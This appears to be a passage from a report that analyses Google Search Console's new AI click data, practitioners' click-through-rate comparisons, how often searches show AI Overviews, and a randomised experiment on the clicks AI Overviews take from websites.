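A second test would check the method more than the 0.9% figure. Google's direct counts for ten sites, which Schwartz collected in December, ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%, so another site could get a very different result even if both results were correct. The best check would use Shepard's own site. Wilson-Beales was already comparing two periods on the day Google released the click data, so the reports evidently include data from before December. If they go back far enough, Shepard can compare his estimate with the AI clicks reported for the weeks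 around his opt-out.

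## Reading Google's own click data, published since December 2026

On 1 December 2026, Google added clicks and click-through rates to Search Console's report on AI features. Site owners can now look up the click-through rate, which Shepard had to estimate from a month of lost traffic and put at 0.9%. Some publishers had been waiting for these figures before testing the opt-out. Three weeks before the release, Abu-Fadel (2026) gave the Daily Mail and Trusted Reviews as examples in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*.

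### What the report now shows

Loew (2026) announced the change for Google in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates*. The same day, Schwartz (2026) quoted the definitions from Google's updated help page in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. Google counts a click when someone follows a link to the site from one of Search's AI features. The definitions of impressions and CTR are unchanged.

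The report gives one figure for AI Overviews and AI Mode together. Their rates could be very different, because an AI Overview has ordinary results below it that may get the click instead, while AI Mode usually has none. If a fifth of a site's AI impressions came from AI Mode, a combined click-through rate of 1% could mean 1% in both features, or 0.5% in AI Overviews and 3% in AI Mode.

Google also announced two other kinds of data. One is query groups, which sort searches by topic so that site owners can see what people were looking for when their site appeared in an AI answer. Google told Schwartz that it doesn't show the individual searches because so many are unique that showing them wouldn't meet its privacy standards. A group can therefore mix searches where people need to visit a site with searches that a one-line answer settles.

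The other addition is impression share, which measures how much of the possible AI visibility a site gets. Google reports it in bands of 20 percentage points, according to Sanchez (2026) in *Search Console AI Clicks*, so a site could nearly double its share without changing band. On 1 December, Southern wrote that query groups and impression share were still to come, so some owners may have received the click data first.

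The click data go back about three months. Sanchez looked on 6 December and used figures from 5 September to 4 December. Impressions go back to 18 May, according to *AI search data is in Search Console now*, an article about the report's first release in June. If the clicks start in early September, site owners can't use them to see how clicks changed when Google began opening some AI Overviews at full length, which was reported on 31 August. The early weeks may not stay available, so anyone who wants a record of autumn 2026 would be safer exporting the data soon.

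### Google's claims

Google published some figures of its own with the new data. In the largest, it said its AI features "are sending billions of clicks to the web every week". Google's Nick Fox had already said this in July. Southern (2026) pointed out at the time, in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, that nobody could check it. Because Google said "billions" both times, we can't tell whether the number rose or fell between July and December.

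"Billions" of clicks a week is also hard to judge without a comparison. Google had said in June that AI Overviews alone had over 2.5 billion monthly users, so two billion clicks a week would be less than one per user, and even five billion would be no more than two. The claim doesn't include the number of AI impressions that produced the clicks, or the number of clicks the same searches would have sent to websites without an AI answer. Site owners can now check the clicks to their own sites, but they can't verify Google's total.

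Google's second claim is that, among sites that get AI impressions every day, "50% see a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall". The other half see the same rate or a lower one, so the typical site gets no clear advantage from either.

Google counts sites here rather than clicks, so a local plumber and a national newspaper each count once, even if the newspaper has ten thousand times as many impressions. Half of all sites could therefore do better in AI features even if most AI impressions went to sites that did worse. Google also doesn't give the size of the difference, and it excludes sites that don't appear in AI answers every day.

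Sanchez also quotes the announcement's claim that nearly a third of people's clicks from AI features go to "a site they haven't visited from Search in the past year". This would be evidence that AI answers help people discover new sites only if the share were lower for ordinary results, and the quoted claim doesn't include that comparison. Some of these people may also already know the site and normally go to it directly.

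### How one large site can set the average

Schwartz provided the most detailed early check from outside Google. His ten sites had 165 million AI impressions and about 250,000 AI clicks, a combined CTR of 0.15%. The rate for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%.

The combined figure is a weighted average, meaning that each site counts in proportion to its impressions. Schwartz reports that one site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. Separating it from the others gives a very different picture:

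| | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 153.1 million | 171,250 | 0.11% |
| Other nine together | 11.9 million | 78,750 | 0.66% |
| All ten | 165 million | 250,000 | 0.15% |

The other nine sites together had a click-through rate of 0.66%, about six times that of the largest site. This is still a weighted average, so a few of the bigger sites among the nine may dominate it.

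The average is much higher if each site counts equally. Three of the ten sites had rates of 4.74%, 4.23% and 3.58%, two more had at least 1%, and five were below 1%. These rates put the simple average between 1.5% and 2.4%, at least ten times the weighted one. Both averages are correct, but only the weighted one describes the typical AI impression in the sample. Neither is a good forecast for another site, because the highest rate was 53 times the lowest.

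Shepard's 0.9% would probably be near the middle of Schwartz's list. It is about six times the weighted average, mainly because Schwartz's largest site pulls that average down.

Google's claim of billions of clicks also suggests that 0.15% is too low for the web as a whole. At that rate, two billion clicks a week would require about 1.3 trillion AI impressions, or more than 500 for each of 2.5 billion users. At 0.9%, the figure is about 90 per user. Since one AI answer can give impressions to several sites, 90 is plausible, but 500 would mean the average user sees a great many AI answers each week.

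The same effect occurs within a single site. A page that appears in AI answers a million times but rarely gets clicked can lower the whole site's AI CTR, even if every other page does well. A site owner with a low rate should look at the pages with the most impressions before concluding that AI links perform poorly across the site.

### Other early checks

Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, also examined ten sites and found that the AI CTR was less than half the web search CTR. These were probably not Schwartz's ten, since Southern's article came out on 1 December and Schwartz wrote the next morning about sites he had looked at himself. Still, the matching number of sites is a reason not to count the two as separate confirmations. If Southern pooled clicks and impressions across the sites, one large site could have dominated his result too.

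Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, found that Google's 50% claim didn't hold for most of the sites he checked. He doesn't say how many sites he checked, and warns that they aren't a fair sample of the web. On the typical site, AI features brought a noticeable minority of search clicks, usually with a lower click-through rate than the site had overall.

He also compared two periods and found that AI impressions rose on every site, while the AI CTR fell on most. Wilson-Beales concludes that being seen more often doesn't necessarily bring more readers. But clicks can rise even when the CTR falls. For example, if impressions rise by 50% and the CTR falls by 20%, clicks rise by 20%. Google's move to fully opened AI Overviews may also have contributed to the lower CTR by adding impressions.

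Sanchez, at the marketing agency BlakSheep Creative, found the opposite of Wilson-Beales. The AI click-through rate was higher than the overall rate on all five client sites he reports. The table also includes Shepard's estimate and Schwartz's own site, Search Engine Roundtable.

| Site | AI CTR | Overall CTR | AI CTR divided by overall CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle title and registration service | 2.8% | 1.45% | 1.9 |
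| Trash can cleaning company | 2.4% | 1.52% | 1.6 |
| Bail bonds company | 1.8% | 1.05% | 1.7 |
| Commercial cleaning company | 1.6% | 0.41% | 3.9 |
| Portable storage company | 1.2% | 0.25% | 4.8 |
| Search Engine Roundtable | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.8 |
| Shepard's site (estimate) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.3 |

Sanchez chose client sites with enough AI traffic to compare, which may favour sites that do well in AI answers. The summary of his article says AI links did better on "most sites", so they may have done no better on some. The agency offers a free "AI Click Check" on the same page, so it benefits if business owners get interested in these clicks.

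The last column depends heavily on how well a site does in ordinary search. The portable storage company has the highest ratio but the lowest AI CTR of the five clients. Its ratio is high because its overall CTR is only 0.25%. That may be because many of its ordinary links are so far down the page that few people see them. Across the five clients, the overall CTRs differ by a factor of six and the AI CTRs by a factor of little more than two.

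The kind of site may explain much of the disagreement. Someone who needs a bail bond or a storage unit has to contact a company, while the summary may satisfy someone with a question about the news. Schwartz likewise thinks the rate depends on the search, the content and whether the AI answer gives people a reason to click. In his polls on X and LinkedIn, slightly more people reported a higher CTR in the main report than reported a higher one in the AI report. That roughly fits Google's 50%, although people who answer such polls aren't a representative sample either.

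Other practitioners are analysing their own sites. For example, Haynes (2026) used her own data in *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC* to discuss what site owners can do with the reports.

### Comparing AI links with ordinary ones

The main Performance report includes the AI clicks and impressions, so anyone who judges a site's AI CTR against its CTR in that report, as Google, Schwartz and Sanchez all do, is comparing a part with the whole.

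That usually makes the difference look smaller than it is. Sanchez's client in vehicle titles had 1,710 AI clicks from 60,500 AI impressions, a rate of 2.8%. These were about half of its clicks from Google, so it had about 3,420 clicks in total. At its overall click-through rate of 1.45%, that means about 236,000 impressions. Removing the AI figures leaves 1,710 clicks from about 175,000 impressions, or 1.0%. The AI links therefore had nearly three times the rate of the ordinary links, though only about twice the overall rate.

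Even the 1.0% is probably too high, because subtracting the AI impressions also removes ordinary impressions from searches in which the site appeared in both places. If every AI impression came from such a search, the ordinary CTR would be 0.7%, so the true figure is between 0.7% and 1.0%.

Double appearances can also make AI links look worse than they are. Suppose a site gets 10 clicks from 1,000 AI impressions and 10 clicks from 1,000 ordinary impressions, a CTR of 1% for each. If 500 of the impressions of each kind come from the same searches, the main report counts those searches once and shows 20 clicks from 1,500 impressions, or 1.3%. The AI CTR is then below the overall rate, even though AI links do as well as ordinary ones. This may be why some sites are in the lower half of Google's 50% claim.

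The mix of pages matters too. *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* (Southern, 2026) found that AI links had a lower CTR than regular results across whole sites, but a higher CTR when compared on the same pages, for every page type except homepages. The example below uses invented numbers to show how both results can be true.

| | Ordinary results | AI features |
|---|---|---|
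| Homepage | 3,000 clicks from 10,000 impressions (30%) | 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions (5%) |
| All other pages | 900 clicks from 90,000 impressions (1%) | 380 clicks from 19,000 impressions (2%) |
| Whole site | 3,900 clicks from 100,000 impressions (3.9%) | 430 clicks from 20,000 impressions (2.2%) |

On pages other than the homepage, AI links have twice the click-through rate of ordinary results, but across the whole site their rate is little more than half that of ordinary results, because the homepage gets most of the ordinary clicks. Many people who click a homepage have searched for the company by name and were going to visit it anyway, so an AI link to an article can't be expected to have as high a rate.

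Southern's finding means the site-wide comparison can mislead an owner who wants to know how AI links perform on articles or product pages. Comparing the two rates for the same pages and dates is better. Even then, the AI link and the ordinary one may appear for different searches, so a higher AI CTR doesn't prove the AI answer made people more likely to click.

### A direct figure for Shepard's site

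Shepard doesn't seem to have published Google's click figures for the site he tested. He should have access to them for at least the weeks after the opt-out, because the site was back in AI answers by 30 October. Whether they also cover the weeks before it depends on when he opted out.

Counting AI clicks directly would be much more precise than estimating them by subtraction. In the reconstruction of his test, the site had 21,000 AI impressions and 189 AI clicks in four weeks. Random variation in 189 clicks gives a 95% range of about 0.8% to 1.0% for the click-through rate, compared with 0.5% to 1.3% when the clicks are calculated from two much larger totals.

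If Google's data showed a click-through rate of 0.5% for the same weeks, below the study's 0.9%, AI features would account for only 105 of the 189 clicks that the site lost. The other 84 would need another explanation, such as the halo effect or an unrelated fall in traffic. A rate of 1.2%, or 252 clicks, would suggest either that the site kept about 63 of those clicks during the opt-out because people used its ordinary links instead, or that its traffic was growing for another reason.

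Until then, the other sites only weakly support Shepard's estimate. Their rates range from 0.09% to 4.74%, so 0.9% is unremarkable, but almost any estimate below 5% would have looked plausible.

### Other traps in the report

Top Stories headlines sometimes appear inside an AI Overview, which can make AI click data harder for news publishers to interpret. In July the trade publication Press Gazette reported NewzDash data on UK results for trending news topics. Of the results with a Top Stories box, a sizeable minority had it inside the AI Overview. According to Wilson-Beales, Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the AI report counts clicks on those headlines. If it does, a news site's AI CTR may be high because people click the headlines, which would make it a poor measure of clicks on the source links in the summary. He suggests choosing ten stories with a high AI CTR, searching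 for their topics while they are still in the news, and saving screenshots of where the links appear.

Recent articles can also raise the rate. On the two sites where Wilson-Beales checked this, they had a higher AI CTR than older articles. They also had a higher CTR in Search overall, so the reason may be that people click news more often wherever it appears.

The AI report for Discover can look very different from the one for Search. On most of the publisher sites that Wilson-Beales checked, AI features accounted for a large share of visibility in Discover but a much smaller share of clicks. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)* says the chart may leave out days with very small numbers, although the totals include them. The daily points on the chart can therefore add up to less than the total.

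The tables are limited to 1,000 rows, so a site with 5,000 pages in AI answers can't get its total by adding them up. The report shows a dash or a similar mark when a value isn't available, but Google changes it to a zero in the exported file. A page with missing data then looks like a page that nobody clicked, and including it in an average makes the AI CTR too low.

For now, owners have to do this work by hand. Wilson-Beales notes that the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect Google's data, doesn't include the AI clicks and impressions. Tools that depend on the API can't gather the figures from thousands of sites, which is one reason the early checks cover five or ten sites.

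## How many searches show an AI Overview

A site's AI impressions depend partly on how often Google shows AI answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Over 80% Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews*, wrote on 26 October that more than four in five Google searches now had one. The counts behind that claim come from companies that sell search marketing software. These companies check only the search terms they have chosen to track, called keywords, and not all Google searches. By autumn 2026, AI Overviews appeared for well over half of the keywords on the main US lists. The share of actual searches could be higher or lower, and Google doesn't seem to have published it.

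### The counts behind "over 80%"

Schwartz cites Semrush, SE Ranking and seoClarity. The broadest evidence seems to be a chart from Semrush Sensor, a tool that tracks Google's results pages daily. Schwartz shows the chart but doesn't give its latest value in the text or explain which keywords it covers. The other counts are either for particular kinds of search or below 80%. A fourth company, Ahrefs, had published a similar figure on 2 October.

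| Company | What it checked | When | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | 400 US commercial keywords, desktop | August 2026 | 88% |
| SE Ranking | 1,000 US brand keywords | Published 22 October 2026 | 82.5% |
| seoClarity | US keywords in several industries | About September 2026 | Over 62% (55% to 84% by industry) |
| Ahrefs | US keywords that include a brand, desktop | 29 September 2026 | 82.9% |

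Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers* reports that 88% of the keywords it tracked showed an AI Overview, up from 46% a year earlier. The keywords cover banking, software and online shopping, and are ones people search shortly before they buy, such as "hubspot vs salesforce". Review searches rose most, from 30% to 89%, according to *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds* (Rijo, 2026). These keywords don't represent other kinds of searches, such as those for the weather or a football score.

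Studies also define "commercial" queries differently. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) found AI Overviews on only 8% of commercial queries in February 2026. Seer classifies a query by what else Google shows on the page, such as a box of popular products, while Semrush uses the words in the query.

SE Ranking searched for brand names. Schwartz assumed that AI Overviews would appear more often for many searches without a brand, and the Ahrefs data partly support this. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* that in September, AI Overviews appeared for an average of 78.3% of Ahrefs' keywords without a brand and 73.3% of those with one. The 83% in Ahrefs' headline is for brand keywords on one day at the end of the month.

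Ahrefs collected 232.8 million results pages from July to September, about 40% of them for brand keywords. If that share was the same in September, roughly 76% of all the pages it collected that month had an AI Overview. The rate was rising quickly, so it may have passed 80% by the time Schwartz wrote. Ahrefs doesn't say how many different keywords these pages cover.

### Why a share of keywords isn't a share of searches

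Most of these counts give every keyword the same weight, however often people search for it. Suppose a company tracks 20 keywords. Four are the names of very popular websites, which get 150,000 searches a month each and show no AI Overview. The other 16 get 25,000 searches a month each, and all of them show one. The company would count AI Overviews on 80% of its keywords, although they appear in only 40% of the searches.

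| | Keywords | Searches a month |
|---|---|---|
| With an AI Overview | 16 | 400,000 |
| Without one | 4 | 600,000 |
| Share with an AI Overview | 80% | 40% |

The company could truthfully report that 80% of keywords show an AI Overview, but 80% of searches in a headline would be double the real figure of 40%. If Google then added AI Overviews for two of the four website names, the share of keywords would rise from 80% to 90%, and the share of searches from 40% to 70%.

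SE Ranking's data on brand names follow the same pattern as the example. AI Overviews appeared for 63.3% of names with over a million US searches, but 85.2% of those with fewer than 50,000, according to Deda (2026), in *AI Overviews Appear on 82.5% of US Brand Searches [Study]*. Semrush's commercial keywords follow the opposite pattern, and weighting them by estimated search volume raises the share with an AI Overview from 88% to 97%.

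Two Ahrefs studies from 2025 also disagree. *AI Overviews Have Doubled (25M AIOs Analyzed)* found AI Overviews for 16.48% of US keywords but only 11.8% of US search volume. Stan Ventures reported that the other study found them for 9.46% of keywords and 54.61% of searches by volume. That study included some countries where Google hadn't launched the feature, which lowers the keyword share. Stox's *Insights From 55.8M AI Overviews Across 590M Searches* also found that AI Overviews were more common on queries with higher search volume. Because the results differ so much, we can't use a standard correction to convert a share of keywords into a share of searches.

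Keyword lists also miss many rare searches. These are probably longer than average, and longer queries are more likely to show an AI Overview, so leaving them out may make the counts too low.

A better method is to record what a representative group of people search for, because each query then counts as often as people search for it. The Pew Research Center did this with 900 US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, so some pages may have differed from what the participants saw. The figure is also too old to test a claim about October 2026, and nobody seems to have published a newer one like it.

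Google could report how many searches show an AI Overview, but the numbers it publishes measure other things. Its 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews include people who see anywhere from one to hundreds a month. Impression share, which Southern described in December, covers only one site at a time.

### Country, device and method

AI Overviews are much less common in some countries. SE Ranking found them for 40.4% of brand searches in Germany, about half the US rate. *ブランド検索の83%にAIによる概要、Ahrefs調査は米国・デスクトップ* (日高, 2026) warned Japanese marketers against using Ahrefs' 83% figure because the sample had no Japanese results and no phones.

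Semrush's commercial study also left out phones. On a phone, an AI Overview may show no sources until the user selects "Show more", as Chapekis and colleagues point out. So an AI Overview can count towards these percentages without giving any site an AI impression.

The count can also depend on whether the software is signed in to a Google account. Until early 2025, users had to sign in to see AI Overviews, so a company that checked Google without an account would have missed them. Some of the growth it recorded that spring may be due to Google dropping the sign-in requirement rather than showing AI Overviews on more searches.

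Some AI Overviews load after the rest of the page, and software that saves the page too early will miss them. Searching the page's code for the words "AI Overview" can have the opposite effect and count one that isn't there. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports seven pages with a hidden message that no AI Overview was available. The study excluded those pages, but a simpler program might have counted them. Collapsed AI Overviews usually count the same as open ones, although the user sees much less of them.

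The result can also change from one check to the next. SE Ranking checked each US brand name three times, and 11.4% of the names showed an AI Overview in some checks but not in others. Depending on how the checks are counted, the share of names with an AI Overview is 75.6% (every time), 82.5% (on average) or 87% (at least once).

### The jump in September 2026

For a long time, AI Overviews were less common on brand searches than on others. Marketing Mix's *1 in 5 Google Searches Now Show AI Overviews* cites an earlier Ahrefs count that found them on 13.1% of queries that named a brand and 24.9% of those that didn't. That gap had nearly closed by the end of September 2026.

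The search analytics company DemandSphere has the clearest record of the change, because it checks its brand keywords every day. According to its *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026), the share with an AI Overview was 26% on 1 September and stayed near 27% for most of the month. It reached 90.5% on 27 September, fell to 82% two days later and then stayed above 80%. The series combines all the countries and devices the company tracks, but DemandSphere doesn't say how many keywords it includes.

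Ahrefs also checked the names of 100 global brands once a week, and saw the increase in two steps:

| Date in 2026 | Brand names with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| 1 July | 5 of 98 usable results |
| 26 August | 13 of 100 |
| Last check before 9 September | 16 of 100 |
| 9 September | 42 of 100 |
| Last check before 30 September | 46 of 100 |
| 30 September | 63 of 100 |

On 30 September the marketer Chris Long checked 100 large companies and found AI Overviews for 93 of them. Long didn't publish the full list, so we can't tell how much of the difference from Ahrefs' 63 comes from the choice of companies.

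These counts all show that Google greatly expanded AI Overviews on searches for brand names in September, but the exact date differs between them. Southern notes that late September isn't a confirmed launch date.

In Ahrefs' larger sample, the share of keywords with an AI Overview rose less, from a monthly average of 65.1% in August to 73.3% in September. That sample includes any search that contains a brand, such as a question about a company's prices, and many of those already had AI Overviews. The change mostly affected searches for a brand's name alone. Many people type such names just to reach a website, so the share of all searches with an AI Overview may have risen more than the share of keywords, as it did in the example of the 20 keywords.

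### Earlier levels

Semrush tracked more than 10 million keywords on US desktop during 2025. AI Overviews appeared for 6.49% of them in January and 13.14% in March, according to Search Engine Land, which described the March figure as a share of "all U.S. desktop searches". The rate peaked near 25% in July and fell to about 16% by November, according to Aigazine.

SQ Magazine reported that another company, BrightEdge, found AI Overviews on about 48% of the queries it tracked in February 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. BrightEdge's figure for early 2025 was more than twice Semrush's for March. Because the companies' figures differ so much, a trend is only reliable within one company's data. Most of the difference between Semrush's 16% in November and BrightEdge's 48% in February could come from the choice of keywords, so the two figures don't show that coverage tripled in three months.

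Schwartz wrote in October that the share was 50% "in June of last year", which would be June 2025, but he probably meant June 2026. Search Engine Roundtable appears to number its articles in order, and the one he links to for the 50% is about 590 articles older than the October one. The site had published roughly 180 articles in the month before the October one, which puts the linked article around June or July 2026. A share of 50% in June 2025 would also be twice the peak that Semrush recorded that summer. If the correct date is June 2026, the share rose from 50% to over 80% in about four months instead of sixteen.

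### A much lower academic count

Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews for 7,583 of the 55,393 queries (13.7%) they tested between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Every day they took the trending searches in 19 categories from the US version of Google Trends, Google's public tool for seeing what people are searching for. Their software typed each query into a fresh browser in Virginia with no account or search history, waited for the page to finish loading, and fully opened any AI Overview it found.

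The method is careful and well documented, but trending searches are unusual. More than half of the sample was about sports, and 9.8% of those queries showed an AI Overview. About 41% of all queries in the sample had two words, and only 3.4% of those showed one. Some queries trended for several days, so they appeared more than once. Without the repeats, the overall rate was 16.0%.

An AI Overview appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries, but fewer than 8% of queries were questions. If half the queries had been questions, the same two rates would have given an overall figure of 37%. The rate varied almost as much by topic, from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure.

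*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found AI Overviews on 97.0% of 499 English queries. Google may have expanded the feature between the two studies, but the choice of queries probably explains much of the gap. It would be misleading to cite either number as "the share of Google searches" that show an AI Overview.

Neither academic figure refutes the 80% claim. The trending searches date from months before the September jump, and the share of short queries, such as names of teams and celebrities, that show an AI Overview may have changed since. Xu and colleagues have released their code, so someone could rerun the test and measure the change.

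### What wider coverage does to a click-through rate

When Google shows more AI Overviews, a site can gain impressions much faster than clicks. One reason is that AI Overviews often link to sites that users wouldn't otherwise have seen on the page, which gives those sites extra impressions. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

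Seer Interactive saw impressions grow much faster than clicks in autumn 2025. Its figures cover informational searches where an AI Overview cited one of the brands it tracks:

| 2025 | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 15,797,234 | 398,798 | 2.52% |
| October | 33,100,739 | 400,271 | 1.21% |
| November | 39,500,144 | 301,783 | 0.76% |

In October, the brands' CTR fell by half, but the number of clicks barely changed, so the lower rate didn't mean that they had lost half of their visitors. These rates include clicks on ordinary results, so they aren't comparable with Shepard's 0.9%, which is for AI links alone.

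The 17.3 million extra impressions in October came with fewer than 1,500 extra clicks, or less than one click per 10,000 impressions. That rate is so low that the brands may have lost clicks on searches where they already appeared and made up the loss with clicks from the new impressions. Steady clicks therefore don't prove that AI Overviews didn't reduce clicks on some searches. In November, impressions rose by another 19% but clicks fell by a quarter.

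Seer can't tell whether the brands earned more citations through their own work or Google changed how it chose sources. It also labeled each search by its most recent results page and used that label for every earlier month. Some searches labeled as having an AI Overview may not have had one in September, so part of the increase in impressions could have come from Google adding AI Overviews later.

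The spread of AI Overviews to searches for brand names in September 2026 could have lowered AI click-through rates in a similar way. When someone searches for a company and clicks its ordinary result, a link to the company in the AI Overview gets an impression but no click.

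## What the click-through rate cannot show: visits that AI answers take away

Shepard's 0.9% counts visits that a site received through its links in AI answers. It leaves out people who read the answer and visited no website, but would have if Google had shown only ordinary results. Because these displaced clicks never happened, they don't appear in any site's reports, including the click data that Google added in December.

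People often confuse displaced clicks with the AI CTR of a single site, or with the share of searches in which someone clicks any link in the AI answer.

### The same 1,000 searches, measured three ways

Suppose people make 1,000 searches, and each shows an AI Overview with links to five sites, for a total of 5,000 AI impressions. They click 30 of those links and 340 ordinary results. Without the AI Overviews, they would have clicked 620 ordinary results. These totals are close to what Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured in a randomised experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. The figures for the single site are invented.

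| Visits from 1,000 searches | With AI Overviews | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| All websites, from AI links | 30 | 0 |
| All websites, from ordinary results | 340 | 620 |
| All websites, total | 370 | 620 |
| One site, from AI links | 8 | 0 |
| One site, from ordinary results | 16 | 32 |
| One site, total | 24 | 32 |

The average AI CTR is 0.6% (30 clicks from 5,000 impressions). Someone clicks a link in the AI answer in about 3% of searches, and websites together lose 250 visits. The single site appears in 400 of the AI answers and gets 8 clicks from them, so its AI CTR is 2%, more than three times the average. It still gets a quarter fewer visits than it would without AI Overviews.

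Another site could gain if it ranked too low to get any ordinary clicks, because every AI click would be an extra visit. Some Reddit communities may have benefited. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found that AI Overviews raised activity there by about 12%, although AI Mode largely erased the gain.

The share of searches with a click in the AI answer is easy to confuse with an AI CTR, which covers a single link. The Pew study of browsing in March 2025 found that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to results pages with an AI Overview. That is close to Shepard's 0.9%, but it covers up to three links at once. If each of three links had an AI CTR of 0.9%, people would click one of them in about 2.7% of visits. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* reported a user-experience study with much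 higher shares, 7.4% on desktop and 19% on phones.

### Why one site's opt-out can't measure the loss

If the site in the example opts out, it loses its 8 AI clicks and keeps its 16 ordinary ones, assuming nobody switches from one link to the other. The owner would correctly calculate an AI CTR of 2% and might conclude that AI Overviews bring in a third of the site's visits.

That conclusion holds only for a page that has an AI Overview anyway. The opt-out compares 24 visits with 16. To measure displacement, the owner would have to compare 24 with the 32 visits the site would get without an AI Overview, which is impossible while the AI Overview stays on the page, however large the site or long the test. Agarwal and Sen make the same point about the opt-out as a remedy for publishers.

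Measuring the lost visits requires removing the AI answer for some users and not others. Google can do this on its own pages, and outside researchers can do it in the user's browser.

### The experiment that hid AI Overviews

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 took part. The researchers had planned for about 1,500 in their registered study plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). They excluded 19 people who evaluated search results for Google, according to PPC Land.

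Each participant installed a Chrome extension that randomly assigned them to one of three groups. For 374 people, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. It recorded each person's searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

The extension also recorded when it hid an AI Overview. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare searches for which Google had produced an AI Overview in both groups, which matters because Google doesn't choose those searches at random. Google produced an AI Overview for about 41% of the 68,089 searches in the two main groups.

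| Searches for which Google produced an AI Overview | Shown | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid clicks to websites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without such a click | 73% | 54% |

AI Overviews reduced unpaid clicks by 39.8% and raised the number of zero-click searches by 34.5%. (Both percentages come from unrounded figures in the June revision of the paper. The April draft had 38% and 33%.) The click count includes clicks on links inside the AI Overview, so 39.8% is the net loss after counting visits from those links. They brought about 8% of all clicks.

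The two groups clicked about equally often when Google produced no AI Overview for the extension to hide. This is good evidence that the difference in clicks comes from the AI Overviews and not from the people in each group or the extension itself.

More than half of the searches in the table ended without a click even when the extension hid the AI Overview, so a zero-click search does not necessarily mean a lost visit. UCLA Anderson Review reported that as many as 68% of US Google searches ended without a click to a website in early 2026. In the April draft, the share of all searches that ended without a click was 60% with AI Overviews and 50% without them, so most zero-click searches would have ended that way anyway.

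Almost all of the loss occurred when the AI Overview was at the very top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared. Removing one from there raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60, an increase of 88%, which means that adding one reduces clicks by 47%. AI Overviews further down had no measurable effect. However, Google decides where they go, so the searches that put one at the top may also differ from those that put one further down.

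The highest ordinary result lost the most clicks. It got 0.12 clicks per search when an AI Overview was above it, instead of 0.23, a fall of almost half. The effect was clear for informational searches, which made up 71% of the sample. Agarwal and Sen couldn't distinguish the effect from zero for searches meant to reach a particular site or buy something.

#### Searches, ads and the quality of the lost clicks

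AI Overviews could in theory make up for the lost clicks by encouraging people to search more. The April draft shows no clear sign of this. People who saw AI Overviews made 98 searches on average over the two weeks, about five more than people who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out 20 extra searches per person. But the draft also reports each person's total clicks, which already include the effect of any extra searches. On searches that produced an AI Overview, people who saw it made about 16 visits to websites, compared with 23.5 for people who didn't.

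Both groups clicked on ads about 0.02 times per search. Because people click ads so rarely, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The June revision added a test of whether the lost clicks were worth having. Agarwal and Sen checked how often people used the browser's back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed on the page. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. If AI Overviews mostly removed poor visits, the group without them should have had a larger share of poor visits. Suppose 20% of the visits that remain end within ten seconds, and 40% of the lost ones would have. The lost visits are about two fifths of the total without AI Overviews, so the share would rise from 20% to 28% when the extension hides AI Overviews. The study didn't measure sales or subscriptions, so the lost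 visits could still have been worth more or less to the websites than those that remained.

Users didn't report a better experience with AI Overviews either. In a survey at the end, both groups gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The averages for satisfaction and quality were about 4 out of 5. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) urges regulators to use the experiment, but its headline goes too far in saying that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing". People might save a few seconds on many searches without rating Google any higher two weeks later, and over 95% of participants in both groups hadn't noticed any change to their search pages or weren't sure.

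A search without a click can also succeed, for instance when someone only wants to know a date. Researchers call this "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a way to detect it with a model trained on search sessions that people have reviewed in full. Using a similar method on Agarwal and Sen's data would test the benefit to users better than a general survey.

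#### Limits of the experiment

The results cover desktop users in the United States who take part in paid research. The effect may be smaller on phones. In the user-experience study that The Decoder reported, clicks to websites fell by about two thirds on desktop and nearly half on phones when an AI Overview appeared. Age may matter too, because AI Overviews reduced clicks more among participants over 37.

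Hiding an AI Overview also doesn't recreate the page Google would have shown if the feature didn't exist. Google might have put something else in its place, such as a featured snippet, which quotes a short answer from one website. Some users would have read that and stopped, so the loss compared with a Google without AI Overviews could be less than 39.8%.

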